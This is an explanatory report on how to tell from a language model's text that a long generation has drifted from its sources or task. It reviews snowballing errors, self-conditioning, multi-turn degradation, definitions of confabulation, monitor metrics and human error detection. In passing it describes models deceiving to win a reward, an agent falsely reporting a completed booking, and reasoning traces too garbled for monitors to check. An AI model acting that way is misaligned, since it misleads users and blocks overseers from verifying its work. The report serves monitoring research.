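# Detecting from its text alone that a language model has lost the thread

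## What losing the thread means and what an observer has to go on

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text a piece at a time. Its long outputs (reports, step-by-step reasoning, the records of automated assistants) sometimes stop following their sources or their task while the prose stays just as fluent. Researchers have tried several ways to detect this from the text, without looking at the numbers inside the model.

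Suppose a resident gives a model the minutes of a town council meeting and asks for a two-page account of the plans for a bridge. In the minutes, an engineer reports corrosion in two of the bridge's six bearings, a contractor quotes $400,000 and eight weeks for the repair, and the council postpones its vote until June. The model's answer opens by correctly reporting the corrosion and the quote. Its fourth paragraph begins, "With funding approved in March, work can start in April." The answer then describes an eight-week closure, a detour for the school buses, and a date by which the school should write to parents. The council approved nothing in March, so everything after that sentence depends on a false claim, even though the closure follows from an April start and the detour follows from the closure.

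### How a model writes

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, called the prefix, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of its response.

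So the prefix holds the user's prompt and everything the model has written. The basic loop neither checks the model's sentences before adding them to the prefix nor removes them later. A model can write "that was wrong" and change course, but the wrong sentence stays in the prefix. Once the prefix contains "approved in March", an April closure is a likely continuation. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) attribute the trouble with long texts to this way of writing. They say that a model with no plan for the whole text keeps each sentence coherent with its neighbours but loses the larger structure. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and newer models often write out some reasoning first, which can serve as a plan.

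A program that always took the most probable token (greedy decoding) would produce the same text every time from the same prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin, such text is generic and repetitive, so in practice the program samples, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities. "All" then comes up about 44 times in 100. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The model gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/τ). In the textbook's example, with four candidate tokens, the leading one has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1. This rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95, close to greedy decoding, at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 it falls to 0.27, and the four candidates are nearly level. Because of sampling, an observer can get two different answers to the same question, and the March sentence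 may have been an unlucky draw that a second attempt would have avoided.

Developers now train models to write a reasoning trace by default, which breaks a problem into steps before the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and then uses it as context when generating the answer. A false step in the trace can therefore affect the answer even if the answer never mentions it.

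An agent is a model that can call other programs, such as a search engine or a database. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common design in which the model writes a thought, issues an action and receives an observation, and all three join the prefix before the next round. In their example, the agent is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, controls the program that the remote was made for. It searches for the remote and learns that the program was Front Row. It then searches for "Front Row", finds no such page, tries "Front Row (software)" from the list of suggestions, and answers that the keyboard's function keys control the program.

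The full record of such work is a run. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) writes it as a sequence of outputs, actions and results: s⁰, a⁰, r⁰, s¹, a¹, r¹ and so on. The results deserve an observer's attention because they are the only part the model did not write. Even a complete run can leave out the outcome, the state of the world at the end, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes from the transcript. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

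### Drift and what resembles it

In this report, a model drifts, or loses the thread, at the point in a long generation after which the text no longer follows from its sources, its task or its own valid earlier steps. In the bridge answer, that point is the first sentence of the fourth paragraph. The definition specifies valid earlier steps because text can also follow from an invalid one, as the closure dates do.

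Spataru and colleagues gave an earlier definition under the name semantic drift, in which the text diverges from the prompt's subject and its relevance, coherence or truthfulness steadily declines. To measure this, they split a generated biography into individual facts, checked each against a source of knowledge, and tried the possible places to cut the list in two. For each cut, they averaged the share of supported facts before it and the share of unsupported facts after it. The highest average is the drift score, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. In their illustration, the best cut comes after the eighth fact, with 88% of the facts before it supported and 78% of those after it unsupported, for a score of 0.83.

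The score averaged 0.78 over 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Because the procedure looks for the best cut, it will find some separation even in a shuffled list. The researchers therefore compared each biography with random reorderings of its own facts, and the separation was distinguishable from chance in a little over 40% of the biographies. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, so many of these texts had hardly established a thread before drifting. Biographies are also an easy case because their facts are mostly independent, whereas each claim in the bridge answer depends on the one before. The drift point can be computed only after someone has established which facts are true.

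Work on agents uses several related terms. *Mimosa Framework* uses "semantic drift" for a gradual departure from the original objective. *Graph of States* (2026) uses "context drift" for losing track of one's own earlier reasoning. For example, an agent queries a database's response time in turn 10, although the same query in turn 3 had already ruled out the database as the cause. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses a narrower term, "state drift", for cases where an agent has been shown the current version of a fact but acts on an old or incomplete one. If the trace shows that the agent adopted the current version and then made an error, the paper classifies it as a reasoning failure instead.

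The definition used here covers all of these, but it cannot settle whether there is always a point where the thread is lost. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) puts the onset at the first step that breaks with the agent's role, goal or evidence, and does not count preparatory steps that leave the course unchanged. Its runs have a clear onset because each follows a healthy prefix up to a chosen step and then receives a directive that changes its course. A gradual slide has no such step, so the "point" is partly a convention, roughly the first place where a careful reader could demonstrate the break.

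A single factual slip differs from losing the thread. If the bridge answer had given the quote as $440,000 and never used the figure again, a reader could correct that number and keep the rest. Correcting the March sentence invalidates the remaining pages because they build on it. Someone reading the text as it appears can't tell a slip from a drift when the false sentence arrives, since the difference depends on what the model then builds on it.

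Open uncertainty is not drift either. "It is unclear whether the council approved the money" would be a poor reading of the minutes, but it puts the reader on guard. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should separate confident errors from admitted uncertainty, whether the model declines to answer or marks its answer as a guess. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate the two, and four said that their own work had. The distinction matters in practice because existing detectors flag admitted uncertainty more often than confident error. An uncertain sentence can still start a drift if later paragraphs drop the "unclear"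 and proceed as though the council had voted.

Deliberate deception is the hardest of these related failures to distinguish by reading. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats "lying" in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism with a similar symptom. A model trained to please advocates of the bridge might produce the March sentence word for word. The difference would show, if at all, in the reasoning trace or in a pattern across many answers whose errors all favour one side. A method that catches careless invention may well miss a text written to mislead, because such a text can be consistent. Farquhar says in the University of Oxford's announcement of the work, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, that the most dangerous failures are confident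 and systematic ones.

### Grounding, hallucination and the quarrel over confabulation

A statement is grounded when something checkable supports it: the prompt, a source, a tool's output, a known fact or a valid earlier step. For research agents, Anthropic recommends checking that the retrieved sources support each claim. (Linguists use "grounding" differently, for the signals speakers use to confirm that they have understood each other.) Being grounded is different from being true. If the council had held a second meeting in March and kept no record of it, the sentence about funding would be true but ungrounded.

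From here on, a hallucination means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Older research on summarising and translation used the word for text unfaithful to its source. Later work extended it to errors about the world, broken instructions and faulty logic. Jurafsky and Martin apply it to factually incorrect text, especially invented people and facts. The definition here covers errors about a source and about the world, and adopts Kim and colleagues' condition that the model must not have signalled doubt. Drift can occur without hallucination, as when an answer wanders off into the bridge's Victorian history but every sentence is true. Hallucination can also occur without drift, as with the misquoted $440,000.

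The literature contradicts itself on the term "confabulation". The word comes from medicine, where it describes how patients, often with brain damage, fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive.

Farquhar and colleagues narrow the term to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes correctly names G12C, a variant of the protein KRAS, and sometimes wrongly names another variant, G12D, under identical instructions. In a blog post with the same title, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, proposes testing for this by asking the question again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes. The term excludes mistakes that a model repeats because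 its training data contained a misconception. Later work on resampling has kept this usage, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

Kim and colleagues nearly reverse the meaning of "confabulation". They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in many equivalent wordings, under varied instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any attempt produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. (The name comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people say "two", although they know that it was Noah.) If no attempt succeeds but at least one produces an admission of doubt, they call the case expressed uncertainty. They call the error a confabulation only if every attempt fails and none shows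 doubt. They reason that the clinical word implies missing or unreachable knowledge, and that a model that can answer correctly under another wording can reach the knowledge.

Sotorasib, the standard example of confabulation in the 2024 paper, is therefore a semantic illusion under the 2026 definition. A misconception that a model repeats under every wording was not a confabulation in 2024 but is one in 2026. Both definitions count a case as confabulation when the model gives a different wrong answer each time and never the right one. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked what a protein called STARD10 does and gave four different functions in four answers, none of which matched the reference. The two papers share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. Neither usage is a mistake, because the first concerns whether the answer varies and the second concerns whether the model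 can reach the right one. The 2026 label does depend on how many rewordings are tried, since one more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

Confabulation also has looser senses. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the American standards agency, uses the word for any false content that a system presents confidently. It also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements in the same context, which is almost the same as drift. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, uses the word for fluent, plausible text with a subtle factual mistake, such as "RNA" where "DNA" belongs.

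From here on, "confabulation" means fluent invention that fills a gap in knowledge without intent to deceive, which is the word's older and wider sense. It covers both inventions that change when the model is asked again and those that stay the same, because a reader who has only the text cannot tell which kind they are seeing. Where the difference matters, a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample is called a "self-consistent error".

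### Four levels of access

What an observer can find depends on what he or she has besides the text. There are four levels:

1. The text alone. A reader can look for contradictions, for conclusions that do not follow and for claims that he or she happens to know are false. The bridge answer would probably pass, since nothing in it conflicts with anything else in it.
2. The text with its prompt and sources. Anyone who goes back to the minutes finds the June date quickly. For an agent, the results that came back from its tools belong at this level.
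3. The text plus the right to resample, that is, to have the model answer again with randomness. If nine new accounts out of ten put the vote in June, the March sentence looks like an accident. The new accounts have to start from the original prompt, however. A continuation sampled after the false sentence has that sentence in its prefix and will tend to go along with it.
4. The text plus a second model, which receives the text, with or without the sources, and the job of finding the fault. It can read far more than a person can, and it makes mistakes of its own.

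The order is for convenience. An observer may have a second model but no sources, and the minutes alone would be more useful for the bridge answer than the second model alone.

A fifth level, the model's hidden states, is outside the subject of this report. Hidden states are the numerical activations a model computes while it writes, and researchers who run a model on their own machines can train detectors on them. These detectors have some advantages, notably for errors that survive every rewording, but this report discusses them later only as a contrast. Token probabilities, which some companies return along with the text, are a borderline case. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI provided neither its probabilities nor its hidden states, so they devised a version of their measure that needs only the answers. The measure, semantic entropy, is how widely resampled answers differ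 in meaning. On the models where they could compare the two versions, the answers-only version did about as well as the full one.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's output in order to flag trouble. Take an invented monitor that reads 1,000 long answers, of which 50 have drifted:

| | Drifted | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
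| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of drifted answers that the monitor catches, 40 of 50, or 80%. Some papers instead report the miss rate, which is 20% here. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the monitor flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 40 of 135, or about 30%. The base rate is the share of all answers that have drifted, which is 5% here.

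With 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, seven in ten of the monitor's flags are wrong because so few of the answers have drifted. If half of the 1,000 answers had drifted, the same monitor would raise 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 89%. If only five had drifted, it would raise four correct flags and about 100 false ones, a precision below 4%. Researchers often test detectors on collections in which bad texts are common, and precision measured there is a poor guide to precision where bad texts are rare.

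Most detectors score how suspicious each text is, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without a fixed threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random drifted text as more suspicious than a random sound one. Suppose two drifted answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The drifted answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

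AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as capturing both precision and recall, which is a little loose, because precision changes with the base rate and the two plotted rates do not. When bad texts are rare, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false. Two detectors with equal AUROC can also perform very differently at the strict thresholds a busy reader would need.

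All these figures also depend on what the researchers counted as bad. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect arbitrary errors but scored their method on all wrong answers, including consistent ones it was never meant to catch, so they regard their results as a lower bound. In a long text, the location of the error also matters. *ReFACT* tests separately whether a model can tell that a passage contains an error and whether it can point to the wrong words. A monitor that flagged the bridge answer because of the school buses would be right on the first test but would send the reader to the wrong paragraph.

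## What to look for: how a long text goes wrong and which signs it leaves

The false sentence in the bridge answer, "With funding approved in March, work can start in April", reads no worse than the sentences around it. A reader who waits for the prose to get worse will usually miss the point where the text starts to drift, because of how one error leads to the next.

### How an error feeds on itself

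After "funding approved in", the model has to draw a token even though nothing in the minutes favours any month, and "March" joins the prefix. From then on the model works from minutes that contain no approval and an answer that does. In the kind of text the model learned from, people who write that funding came through in March tend to go on to what happens in April, so the April start and everything that depends on it become likely continuations. The break with the minutes is in a single sentence, and every later sentence fits the one before it.

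Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this effect and devised a test for it. They wanted questions on which a wrong answer would lead the model to invent a supporting claim that anyone could check. They wrote 500 of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime (it always was), whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had), and whether a series of flights connected two cities (none did). ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with a plain yes or no more than 95% of the time and then justified it. In one case GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

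The researchers then asked the model about each false supporting claim separately in a fresh session, for example whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%, so a gap in knowledge does not explain most of these claims. The model had already written its opening word, and the justification had to match it. However, the correct answer to every check was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have scored well without recognising the errors.

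Asking the models to reason before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then invented a third flight to match and used it in its route. Current models reason first by default, so the original yes-or-no version of the test is mostly outdated, but the flight example shows how snowballing can also happen inside a reasoning trace. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly attributes snowballing to earlier wrong text that strengthens the model's learned association with the false continuation.

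### Planted errors in a long calculation

Zhang and colleagues showed that false claims follow false answers, but they did not control how many errors were in the model's context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did control this, using a simple addition task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, so there are few other sources of error. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

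Some of that decline would occur even without drift, in a model whose accuracy stayed constant. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. That chance falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 14 for p = 0.95. But the accuracy of single turns also fell as the run went on, either because a longer prefix is harder to use or because the model's own mistakes in the prefix lead to more.

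To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave each model a record of earlier turns in which they had set the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell for small and large models alike. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue an error-filled record with errors. That explanation is a hypothesis, but the experiment shows that, in this task, errors in the history cause further errors.

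The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking, even when every earlier total was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to write the most likely continuation. The set-up also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, and the models did not go back to their old totals in their thinking. Non-thinking models improved too when the researchers cut the history down to the last few turns. Telling models to check their own work gave mixed results. Models seem to do better when they can work from something other than their earlier answers, which is harder in a long report because each page is supposed to build on the ones before it.

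### Conversations in which models get lost

Reasoning did not keep models from losing the thread in the experiments that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make snowballs for a fight. The user says that Jay makes 20 an hour, then that he wants 60, and then that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The right answer is five, but "three hours" is already in the prefix when the user mentions the melting.

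The team ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance averaged 39% lower when the models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it whole. When a single message listed all the pieces as bullet points, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, declined about as much as the others.

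Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its ten scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than in single messages, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models answered too early, guessed at missing information, and then built on their own wrong attempts. They also neglected the middle of the conversation and made further assumptions in their long replies.

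In a side experiment, the simulated user restated every piece in one last message after the conversation had ended. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the restatement. Given the same list with no conversation before it, GPT-4o scored 90.9. In both cases the final message held everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation seems to account for the 14-point difference.

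Later work has repeated the result on newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. All five did worse when the instruction came in pieces, with losses ranging from 14 points for Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B, so the newer models still lose the thread, though less. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% before any remedy. Its self-training method then recovered 75–100% of the gap, which suggests that training can reduce the weakness and that it is not an inevitable result of predicting text from a prefix. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' dialogues, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence of drift, because follow-up questions may simply be harder.

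Li and colleagues also tested how much of the damage comes from the model's own replies by replaying finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier model reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies barely changed the average gain, so the shorter prefix does not explain it. The net gain was modest, about 108 of 1,924 conversations, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies. Some of the new successes may also be due to chance, since a rerun can give a different result even at temperature 0.

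They then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, removing a single reply improved the result, and in two-thirds of those, there was more than one reply whose removal alone helped. The harmful replies were not mainly the latest ones. An observer looking for the one sentence where a conversation went wrong may find several equally good candidates, or none.

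In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep their ability but misread what the user wants when the request comes in fragments. They dispute that unreliability is the root of the problem. The replays are evidence against misread intent as a complete explanation, because the outcome changed even though the user's messages stayed the same. But blanking the model's replies recovers only part of the loss, and misread intent could well account for much of the rest.

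### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

If early errors shape what follows, a long chain of reasoning should be more at the mercy of chance than a short one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time. Its error-incoherence is 0. A second model is right 27 times and picks one particular wrong option 3 times. By the Brier score, a common scoring method, its error is 0.20, of which 0.18 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.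 The second model is better but more incoherent in this sense, because the term refers to disagreement between repeated answers and not to muddle within any one of them.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. Because harder questions draw longer reasoning, the team also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent but about as accurate. Letting models reason for longer, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

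Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they point out that random variation normally builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it. In a toy experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. When each model ran on its own previous outputs, incoherence rose with every step.

This is compatible with self-conditioning, in which a model sticks to its mistakes, if a different early accident sets the course of each attempt. Each text would then be internally consistent but disagree with the others. That would make resampling useful for long reasoning and explain why a reader with only one text has so little evidence.

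### Visible signs and how far to trust them

Some drifting texts show signs on the surface, which the table lists roughly from most to least trustworthy. The order is a judgement, because the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and few studies measured how often a sign turns up in sound text.

| Sign | What the observer needs | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | The prompt and all later messages | The user withdrew or replaced the constraint |
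| Contradiction of an earlier statement | The text alone, but all of it | The model noticed a mistake and corrected it |
| Name or reference that nobody can find | A search engine, catalogue or database | The source is new, renamed or badly indexed |
| Loop or repetition | The text, or an agent's full run | The agent is waiting for a slow program or retrying after a fault |
| Mixed languages or unreadable reasoning | The raw reasoning trace | Training scored only the final answer |
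| Unusual length | Other answers to the same question | The question is hard |
| Hedging | The text and its sources | The sources really are unclear |

A dropped constraint comes first because anyone with the prompt can demonstrate it. If the resident asked for two pages and a list of costs, an answer without the list has not done what was asked. Omissions are easy to miss, so the reader has to check the answer against each item in the prompt. *FailureScope* (2026) suggests that current models can do badly at keeping track of instructions. The GPT and Claude models failed about nine times in ten on a small group of ten hard conversations that depended on revised instructions or references to something much earlier. DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded on all ten, so not every model has this weakness.

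Orderly reasoning does not guarantee that a required step took place. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) tested whether a model followed a medical protocol for sudden hearing loss. When the model reasoned step by step, the share of compliant answers fell from 54.5% to 25.1% for the target condition and rose from 1.6% to 58.9% for a contrasting condition. The reasoning shifted errors from patients with the contrasting condition to those with the target condition, and a reader who saw only the neat steps would have had no reason to suspect this.

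A contradiction is nearly as good a sign, because at least one of the two statements must be false. But the reader can't tell from the contradiction alone which one it is, and a model that changes its mind may be changing it for the worse. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, studied models that check claims involving numbers. They found that in about 34% of the claims in their main test set, the model began to reason correctly and then went wrong by over-analysing. One claim put money sent home by Kenyans abroad at over 400 billion shillings. One piece of evidence confirmed the figure and another gave the equivalent in dollars, but the model treated the two amounts as different and called the evidence conflicting. Contradictions are also rarer than a reader might hope, and the bridge answer contains none, because in a self-feeding error the later text fits the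 false sentence.

A reference to an article that does not exist is clearly wrong, but one failed search is not enough to establish that the article doesn't exist. An agent looking for "Front Row" found no page under that name and then found "Front Row (software)". When the text names a real person, the reader still has to check what it claims about them. Asked about senators from New Hampshire who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 offered John P. Hale, a real senator who had gone to Bowdoin.

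Loops are easy to see, and in an agent's record they can be serious. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs and roughly estimated that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. All of these runs had failed, so the figures don't show how often successful agents also repeat themselves. In ordinary prose, repetition may result only from the way the program picks tokens, as when greedy decoding produces repetitive text.

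### When the reasoning becomes unreadable

Mixed languages and garbled phrases are among the least reliable signs that a model has lost the thread, though they look like the clearest. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use "language drift" to mean a departure from ordinary human language, which can happen while the reasoning stays on course. They reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that the evaluation group METR had uncovered, in which phrases such as "Ear illusions" appear between ordinary remarks about code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese. Bilingual people do the same in conversation, and Sullivan and Koller doubt whether such mixing counts as language drift.

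Sullivan and Koller's explanation starts from how developers train reasoning models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples, including the wording of the reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks only the final answer, so nothing constrains the wording. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probabilities in human language and those in the model's output. They prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on this distance and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not.

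To see whether drift occurs in practice, the researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. They cut the resulting traces off at various points and asked other models to guess the final answer from what remained. Reinforcement learning left the traces of the Llama and Gemma models harder to follow than imitation did. Qwen's traces were about equally readable either way, and Qwen was the only model that could already solve many of the problems. They conclude that language drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving a task. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems.

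Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This does not show that readable reasoning must reduce performance, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. A model that moved all its probability onto the right answer would drift by this measure even if its reasoning stayed in plain English. The practical evidence for a trade-off is more worrying. When DeepSeek's developers penalised language mixing, the model became easier to read but somewhat worse at its tasks. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the unreadable parts of reasoning traces considerably reduced performance, so those parts apparently helped the model. An unreadable trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it prevents a monitor from checking how the model reached it.

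### Length and hedging

Length is mainly a reason to look more closely. Across different questions, longer reasoning tends to be less accurate because harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, Hägele and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the longer and shorter halves, so rejecting the longer answers would barely improve accuracy. Chungkham and colleagues likewise report that over-analysis can derail reasoning of any length. Length is more suspicious in conversation, where Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, so it makes sense to compare those assumptions with what the user said.

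Hedging can be a sign of error or of sound reasoning. Kim and colleagues noted that detectors already flag admitted doubt more readily than confident error, and a reader who distrusts every "perhaps" will make the same mistake. In the snowball problem, questioning whether any snowballs melt is better than confidently answering three hours. In the Kenyan example, the model's text expressed doubt although the evidence agreed. Readers can distinguish the two cases only by checking the sources. A hedge that later paragraphs drop deserves more attention than one they keep.

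### A good story as a warning

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) found that in several collections of chatbot dialogue, false replies had stronger narratives than true ones. The paper presents this as a partial defence of hallucination, arguing that invention and storytelling may draw on the same capacity. For someone trying to detect drift, the finding is a reason to distrust narrative flow, which most readers take as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

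They measured "narrativity", the degree to which a text resembles a story, with a classifier. They trained it on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories, and took the probability it assigned to "story" as the score, from 0 to 1. On test sets of stories, classifiers of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.81–0.85. The researchers then scored replies from three benchmarks in which each reply already had a label:

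| Benchmark | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

False and truthful replies differ in narrativity in the same direction on all three benchmarks, but the differences are small compared with the spread of the scores, which have standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.19. If the scores followed a bell curve, narrativity alone would separate false from truthful replies with an AUROC of about 0.65 on FaithDial and BEGIN and a near-random 0.53 on HaluEval. On HaluEval, the only benchmark whose false replies all came from ChatGPT, the 75th percentile score was even slightly higher for truthful replies than for false ones.

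The larger gap on FaithDial has further problems. People wrote the original replies, so the false statements are human. The truthful group also included replies labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", which would be unlikely to contain a story in any case. BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2.

The evidence on coherence is weaker still. Sui and colleagues say in their summary that hallucinated outputs are more coherent than truthful ones, but they report no direct comparison of the two. They scored coherence with DEAM, an automatic measure trained to recognise incoherent dialogue using conversations whose meaning its developers had deliberately disrupted. Their analysis relates these scores to narrativity across all the replies. The relation is positive and statistically significant, but narrativity explains almost none of the variation in coherence (pseudo-R²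 = 0.004).

Sui and colleagues call their study preliminary and planned to follow it with experiments on human readers. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above repeated the measurement on newer models, and short chat replies may be a poor guide to long reports. The results do not justify treating a good story as probably false, but they suggest that a reader should not trust a text more because it tells one. In the bridge example, the false account is the more satisfying story because it goes on to a start date, a closure and a letter to parents, while the faithful account ends with a postponed vote.

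## Reading without tools: what people catch and miss

Most people who read a model's output have no monitor and rely on the text, what they already know, and sometimes the text's sources. Researchers have tested how well such readers do, mostly by planting errors in short texts and asking people to judge them. Readers notice contradictions and invented details fairly often, but missing steps much less often. They also flag more of the text, whether or not it is sound, when they dislike the conclusion.

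### Errors planted in short arguments

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. GPT-4V had written the reasoning, and another model and two human annotators had checked that it was sound.

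The researchers then damaged some of these chains of reasoning. For omissions, they removed a sentence that the verdict relied on and smoothed over the gap. For contradictions, they rewrote a step to conflict with an earlier one. For inventions, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system with similar judgements.

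| Chain of reasoning | Share flagged | After subtracting false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Invention | 66.3% | 50.8 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |

Subtracting the false-alarm rate matters because a reader who flagged four chains in ten at random would also flag 40% of the omissions. For yes-or-no judgments, the AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which gives about 0.77 for contradictions, 0.75 for inventions and 0.62 for omissions. Readers were therefore only slightly able to tell a chain with a missing step from a complete one.

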